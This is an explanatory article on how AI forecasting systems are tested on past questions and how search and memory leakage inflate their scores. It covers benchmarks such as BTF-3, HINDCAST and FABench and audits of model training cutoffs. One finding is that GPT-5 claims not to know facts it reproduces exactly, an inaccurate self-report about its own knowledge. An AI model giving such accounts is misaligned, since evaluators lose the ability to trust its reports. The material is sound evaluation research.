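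Because BTF-2 records every search, people can also check why a forecast failed. One question asked whether Brazil's lower house would pass a circular-economy bill by the end of 2025. Opus put the chance at 30% after 17 searches about the bill's number and progress. None of the searches mentioned that Brazil was about to host COP30, the UN climate summit, and wanted an achievement to present there. The house passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened.

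The questions in the third edition, BTF-3, have as-of dates in late April or May 2026. Published counts differ because the set has changed. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), written before August, reports 1,907 questions, of which 392 ask for a number. A later leaderboard in FutureSearch's *Bench to the Future 3 (BTF-3)* (2026), covering runs from June to August, has 2,386 questions, 371 of them numeric. FutureSearch's own system came first on this set with a score of 0.116, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 0.120 (lower is better). Both scores combine the two kinds of question and count each numeric question three times.

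### Did FutureSearch's gains carry over to live tests?

FutureSearch wrote BTF-3, and its own product leads the test. The company also uses the same questions to develop the product, comparing each new version of the product with the old one question by question. A full run costs about $2,000 and takes hours. On the 1,907-question version of BTF-3, FutureSearch's system led Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.010, give or take about 0.003.

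That margin accounts for chance differences in which questions are in the set, but not for the effect of repeatedly tuning on them. FutureSearch acknowledges that a team can overfit a benchmark it uses repeatedly, and treats live tournaments as the real test.

Its live results are good. The bot was first of 163 in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament when the company described its method. In standings it published later in the year, the bot was second of 284, about 20 points behind the leader's 5,803. It won three of the eleven two-week MiniBench contests that Metaculus scored between June and October, and finished outside the top ten once. On ForecastBench it was 19th of 506 entries.

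So a system developed largely on hindcasts does well on questions that its developers could not have tuned it to. This result is weaker evidence that each individual improvement carries over to live questions. A change that gained 0.010 on BTF-3 might have gained 0.002 live, or nothing, and the bot could still rank near the top because it uses a strong model. FutureSearch could test this by entering an old and a new version in the same live tournament and comparing the difference in their scores with the difference on BTF-3.

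### HINDCAST and its choice of markets

Ye and colleagues built HINDCAST on a frozen copy of 18.3 million posts and comments from 20 Reddit forums, written between January 2024 and January 2026. Before returning a document, the database compares its creation time with the as-of date. It does this even when the agent asks for a particular post, so the agent cannot get around the cutoff.

The ranking is safer than RetroSearch's because it comes from a 2025 embedding model, and most of the as-of dates fall later, on 31 January 2026. The vote filter leaves a small gap, since the team kept only documents with a vote score of at least 5, and users may have cast some of those votes after the as-of date.

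The questions are 216 resolved markets from Polymarket. Ye and colleagues tested nine open-weight models with and without access to the archive, and search improved the Brier score of eight. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative improvement, from 0.234 to 0.179. The ninth model, a small one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, worsened from 0.256 to 0.318, perhaps because its long reasoning left too little room for the evidence.

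However, the team chose the markets in a way that favours search. They started with 3,427 markets that had resolved Yes or No. For each, an AI judge searched Reddit for evidence on both sides and rated how strongly the posts supported the side that had won. The team kept only markets with a "strong" rating. Suppose Reddit users discuss 100 markets heavily, and their posts point to the right answer on 60 and the wrong one on 40. A live forecaster would face all 100 and could be misled by searching on 40 of them, but a test that keeps only the other 60 would not measure this risk.

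Wang and colleagues make the same objection, and HINDCAST's results support it. Search raised accuracy by a median of 14 percentage points on markets where the agent found strong evidence, and changed it little where the agent found none. An unselected set would have more markets without strong evidence. The judge was Qwen3-32B, which was also the model with the largest relative gain.

Balancing the answers probably added to the effect. In the full pool, 83% of markets resolved No, but the test set has 106 Yes and 110 No. A forecaster who gave every market a 17% chance of Yes would score 0.141 on the pool and about 0.353 on the test set. A model without search has little to go on besides the base rate, so balancing penalises it for sensibly relying on that rate.

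Search could still make forecasts worse on these favourable markets. The worst category was entertainment, where nearly all the questions were about whether a song would top the Billboard chart that week. Most songs don't, and models without search usually predicted No. With search, they found fans' excitement and treated it as evidence for Yes.

### Other ways to replay the past

*FutureSim* (Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses news instead of Reddit. It feeds an agent articles in date order over a single period to test how well the agent adapts as events unfold, whereas HINDCAST sets a separate as-of date for each market.

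*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) presents a system that lets agents search the live web through a filter. According to Wang and colleagues, the filter is given both the question and its answer. In one case it withheld a prediction of award nominations because the prediction matched the outcome, although it was published two days before the announcement and a live forecaster could have read it. The filter also let through pages of uncertain date, and one of these misled an agent with a price from the wrong day.

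Wang and colleagues' own benchmark, FABench, uses an AI reviewer that is given neither the question nor the answer. It judges only whether the text was public before the as-of date, and withholds the whole page if the date is unclear. It withheld 16% of about 303,000 pages. When the team had it recheck 3,087 pages with more reasoning, it found later information in 14 that it had previously passed.

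FABench also has an archive of 20.1 million news pages captured before the as-of date, which agents can search separately. The archive's keyword ranking uses only documents from before that date. Researchers can therefore measure how much of the benefit of search remains without leakage. Across eight models on 287 questions, the archive alone gave about four fifths of the improvement agents got from the archive and the screened web together. The remaining fifth could come from leakage. It could also come from company and regulator pages that the news archive lacks, since the web helped most on technology, health and culture.

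## Checking what the model already remembers

Even without a search tool, a language model may answer a question using training data that describes the outcome. This is called memory leakage. To avoid it, testers usually ask only about events after the model's knowledge cutoff.

A model may have information from after its published training cutoff, so the cutoff does not fully protect a test. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish the date to tell users when answers may be out of date, not to certify a forecasting test. It may cover only the main stage of training, and user feedback collected later may add some newer information. Some developers, such as Mistral, give no date. The standing instructions in a chat product can also contain news. Those for Claude's app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

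The release date is a safer limit than the training cutoff, because a model's weights normally stay fixed after release. But it leaves fewer questions to test. Suppose a model's training data run through January, the model is released at the end of June, and the hindcast takes place at the end of August. Counting from the cutoff gives seven months of questions, while counting from the release gives two. With two sevenths as many questions, the random error in the score is almost twice as large.

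Paleka and colleagues suggest the compromise of leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff. However, developers now release models sooner after their cutoffs, so the buffer may last until the release date or later. If developers start updating models continuously, there may be no usable period left.

### The dispute over a "superhuman" forecaster

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research group, announced a forecasting bot built on GPT-4o. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported that the bot got 87.7% of 177 Metaculus questions right, compared with 87.0% for the crowd. Their technical report was titled "LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters". The test was a hindcast that assumed GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023.

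Danny Halawi, who led the 2024 hindcast with 914 test questions, ran the bot's code on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, according to his comments quoted in *AI forecasting bots incoming*, an online discussion of the announcement. So the bot improved on the no-skill score of 0.25 by about half as much as the crowd did.

Halawi also disputed GPT-4o's cutoff of October 2023. GPT-4o had information about Mike Johnson becoming Speaker of the US House of Representatives, which happened at the end of that month, and the Metaculus data included a question about it. This example is weak on its own, since the cutoff could include the end of the month. Paleka and colleagues later tested GPT-4o on a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. It normally answered that it had no record of the meeting, but when the instructions stated that its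 cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. Newspapers had already discussed the visit in October, however, so the date could have been a guess, and Paleka and colleagues don't treat the answer as proof.

Halawi's rerun is good evidence that the bot was not at crowd level, but it doesn't show that memory caused the original result. One critic in the discussion found an article dated August 2022 that contained news from April 2024 about Israel and Iran, the subject of a test question. After a co-author replied on Manifold, the critic rechecked the code and confirmed that it looked for the date of a page's last update, though he doubted those dates were reliable. FutureSearch (2024), in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, objected that the bot had beaten the crowd only after a statistical adjustment to its forecasts, and asked whether it would still win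 if the crowd's forecasts were adjusted the same way. FutureSearch sells a rival product and declared the conflict of interest.

Metaculus invited the team to enter the bot in its live tournament and offered to pay for the model calls. In June 2026 the announcement still gave October 2023 as the end of GPT-4o's training data.

### Asking the model what it knows

An easier approach is to tell the model to ignore everything after a given date. *ExAnte* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o was told to assume it was 1 July 2016 and list that year's notable papers on object detection. Its list included YOLO9000, even though that paper did not appear until December.

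*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach more thoroughly with FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. The facts are monthly economic statistics, month-end share prices and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. Each fact becomes a multiple-choice question, with numerical options spaced about one typical monthly change apart. To measure knowledge, the researchers excluded figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. That left 1,340 facts, on which guessing would score about 27%.

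GPT-5 got 76% of these right. A separate prompt listed every option twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a guess by somebody who doesn't know. GPT-5 chose an "I know" option for only 38% of the full set. If a tester keeps only the facts for which a model chooses a guess option, the model will still get some of them right, and the table shows how often. The team counted a model's knowledge as ending when its accuracy fell more than halfway from its 2015–2020 level to chance.

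| Model | Accuracy on disclaimed facts, before its knowledge ends | After its knowledge ends |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 32% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31% | 27% |

The filter worked tolerably for the two weaker models and failed for GPT-5.

When GPT-5 was told "Assume that today is" followed by a date just before the month in question, its claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, going from 76% to 75%. For example, when asked for Intel's closing share price in January 2021, it said that it didn't know and guessed \$55.51, which was exactly right. When told that the date was 31 December 2020, it gave the same figure as a prediction.

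Qian and colleagues recommend measuring where a model's knowledge ends instead of asking. For GPT-5, the measured end matched the stated cutoff, in the third quarter of 2024. Llama-3.3-70B performed no better than chance after mid-2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff of December 2023. Even so, 2022 may not be a safe test year for Llama, because a model that doesn't remember the mortgage rate in a particular month may still remember who won an election, and many forecasting questions are about elections. The facts used in such a check therefore need to resemble the questions in the hindcast.

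### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

Another common check compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier ones, the tester suspects it remembers the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried a version of this check on five leading models, using ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have memorised the answers. They split the questions by date and measured how much each model improved on the crowd forecast. Four of the five improved on it by significantly more in the older half, with a difference of up to 0.061, so the check would have wrongly flagged those four.

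This result depends on the stated cutoffs being accurate to within a month. Zhang and Stadie also tested all five models over the same dates, and the gaps shrank sharply, which supports that assumption.

This is probably because a model legitimately knows more about the period just before its cutoff, and this knowledge goes stale. Forecasting an event two months after the cutoff is easier than forecasting one ten months after it. The same effect makes the check ambiguous when the model could have remembered answers. Suppose a model scores 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, where lower is better. Memory may explain the difference, or the model may have remembered nothing and known more about the earlier period. If it scored 0.20 on both sets, memory could still have improved its score on the earlier questions from 0.25. Zhang and Stadie prove that more questions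 can't resolve this, since the scores reflect only the combined effect of forecasting skill and memory.

### How partial memory improves a score

A model doesn't have to remember an outcome clearly to benefit. Let $h$ be the forecast it would have made honestly and $o$ the outcome, 1 or 0. Zhang and Stadie assume that memory pulls the forecast a share $w$ of the way towards the outcome, so the model reports $(1-w)h + wo$. Its error shrinks from $h - o$ to $(1-w)(h-o)$. If the honest Brier score is $b = (h-o)^2$, the new score is $(1-w)^2 b$, and the inflation is

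$$b - (1-w)^2 b = b(2w - w^2).$$

If a model's honest forecast is 0.4 on a question that resolved Yes, its Brier score is $b = 0.36$. A vague memory that pulls the forecast halfway to the answer, to 0.7, cuts the score to 0.09. That is three quarters of the improvement the model would get from knowing the answer outright. A pull of 30% ($w = 0.3$) still gives 51% of it.

The formula also shows that memory inflates the score most on questions where the outcome was surprising and the training data covered it well. If the honest forecast was 0.9 and the answer was Yes, the score was already 0.01, so perfect memory could improve it by at most 0.01. A tester who knows only that 10% of the questions have leaked therefore can't tell how much the score has improved. The formula leaves out misleading memories, such as a confident newspaper prediction that turned out wrong.

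### Two ways to measure the inflation

Zhang and Stadie propose two methods, both of which need information beyond the scores. One, a regression discontinuity design, tests whether a model's scores suddenly get worse at its training cutoff. Accuracy based on legitimate knowledge should decline gradually over time, but memory of outcomes stops where the training data stop, so a sudden decline at the cutoff is probably due to leakage just before it. The method requires an accurate cutoff date and measures leakage only near that date. It can also underestimate leakage, because the training data may contain little about the last few weeks before the cutoff, and because some questions that resolve just after the cutoff were practically settled beforehand.

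The other method uses a comparison model that can't have memorised any of the outcomes. Suppose the tested model's Brier score is 0.05 better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, and the comparison model's is 0.03 better. The remaining 0.02 is the estimated inflation, which the tester adds to the tested model's score on the earlier questions. This works only if the two models' scores would change over time in the same way without memorisation. A weak comparison model gains little from recent knowledge, so the method counts the stronger model's legitimate advantage as memory. When Zhang and Stadie compared Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, the estimated inflation was 0.055. It was not significant when they used GPT-5, which they had chosen in advance as the better match.

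To test the methods, they planted leakage by training two copies of one Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens of text, including invented news reports about forecasting questions. The reports stated the outcomes for one copy but not for the other. The number of reports per question varied at random from 0 to 64. With no reports, the two copies scored about the same. One report that stated the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. At 64 reports, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth, where the formula had predicted an even larger gain.

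The jump method also found the leakage at the right date, but it estimated the size at 0.052, when the true inflation averaged 0.024 per question. Because 83% of the planted outcomes were No, the model had also learned to lean towards No, which made its forecasts worse on questions after the cutoff. A jump is therefore evidence of leakage, but a tester shouldn't simply subtract it from the model's apparent advantage.

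### What the audit found in current models

Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage in the forecasting models they audited. They compared GPT-5.5's hindcast forecasts with live forecasts that GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1 had made for ForecastBench. GPT-5.5's advantage over the live forecasts dropped by 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124) at its cutoff in December 2025. The largest jump at dates without a cutoff was 0.048.

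This is moderately strong evidence. Only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, and 339 came from after it. When the team used MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 for comparison instead, GPT-5.5's jump was 0.034 and not statistically significant. If the jump exaggerated the inflation as much as it did in the planted test, the true inflation would be about 0.036, but nobody knows whether that ratio applies to GPT-5.5. Even 0.036 would exceed the 0.030 gap between Halawi and colleagues' system and the crowd.

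DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs. Five models whose before-and-after scores had looked suspicious showed no significant inflation under the comparison-model method. But the smallest effect the tests could reliably detect was 0.05 to 0.11 for the jumps and 0.046 to 0.098 for the comparisons, so they would probably have missed inflation of 0.03. Qwen3.5's developer gives only a year as its cutoff, so all the questions might have leaked equally, and the comparison would not have shown it.

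The jump method did work on real models with programming problems, where other researchers had already documented leakage. GPT-4o's rate of correct solutions fell by 9 percentage points at its cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its own. Neither rate dropped significantly at other dates.

### Removing the memory

Some testers try to prevent leakage instead of measuring it. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) do this with TimeSPEC, a system that checks the model's reasoning claim by claim. The model searches with a date filter and drafts a forecast with its reasons. A checker splits the reasons into single claims, looks up when each became public and rejects any that became public after the as-of date. The model then searches again to replace the rejected claims, and the checker reviews the replacements too. The final forecast uses only the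 question and the claims that passed.

The team tested TimeSPEC on 1,942 questions that had resolved before the models' cutoffs. They measured how much of the reasoning behind each forecast came from later information, giving more weight to claims that moved the forecast more. For Qwen3.5-35B, that share fell from 13.1% with search alone to 1.8% with checking, while the Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. For Claude Sonnet 4, the share fell from 4.7% to 0.8%, and the score worsened only slightly, from 0.158 to 0.161. On 827 newer questions, which the models couldn't have memorised, the share after checking was between 2.7% and 4.2%, mostly from search.

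Accuracy may have fallen only slightly because memory helped little in the first place, or because it kept helping without appearing in the written reasons. TimeSPEC checks only what the model writes down, and the model that makes the final forecast still has everything it learned in training. GPT-5 didn't need to state a leaked claim to guess \$55.51 for Intel. TimeSPEC is useful for catching leaks in the stated evidence, but a low leakage share doesn't show that the model made its forecast without relying on memory of the outcome.

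Testers can also anonymise the text, replacing "Intel" with "Company A" so that the model can't connect it to a remembered share price. Glasserman and Lin, cited by Qian and colleagues, did this with news headlines. Anonymising suits short financial texts best. In a longer article, the products, dates and revenue figures may identify the company anyway, and removing them takes away evidence that a real forecaster would use. A question about the next US presidential election seems impossible to anonymise.

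The cleanest remedy is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. Qian and colleagues tested three families of such models, TiMaGPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT, all with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. The models' accuracy on FinDendro was close to chance both before and after their cutoffs, so they had learned too little to serve even as a comparison. A larger model would learn more, but training one is expensive, and its score would still not show how well this year's leading models forecast, which is what somebody choosing between them needs to know.

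### Training on past questions

Developers also use resolved questions to train forecasters, rewarding the model when its probability is close to the outcome. The model learns some of the outcomes in the process. In the comments on *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, FutureSearch's staff expected such training partly to improve a model's judgement and partly just to teach it what had happened since its original cutoff.

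Training on the same questions more than once makes this worse. On the second pass, the model has already received a reward that depended on the answer, so it can score well by remembering. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports severe overfitting from repeated passes and uses a single pass in date order. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, also used a single pass, over more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. Their model searched the web during training. If the search results reveal answers, the model learns to look for leaks, so they filtered the results by date in several layers.

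After this kind of training, the developer's original cutoff no longer applies. If the training questions resolved up to February, a hindcast with an as-of date in January is unfair even when none of its questions appeared in training, because the model has learned the outcomes of related ones. The test therefore has to start after the last training question resolved. One of the models in *AlphaBet* (2026) trained on 52,183 questions that resolved between August 2025 and February 2026, and the team chose its final version using 1,000 questions from March.

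*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids the problem during training by using live questions. Each evening the model forecasts events that should resolve the next day, and the system updates it once the answers arrive. However, the model practices forecasting only one day ahead.
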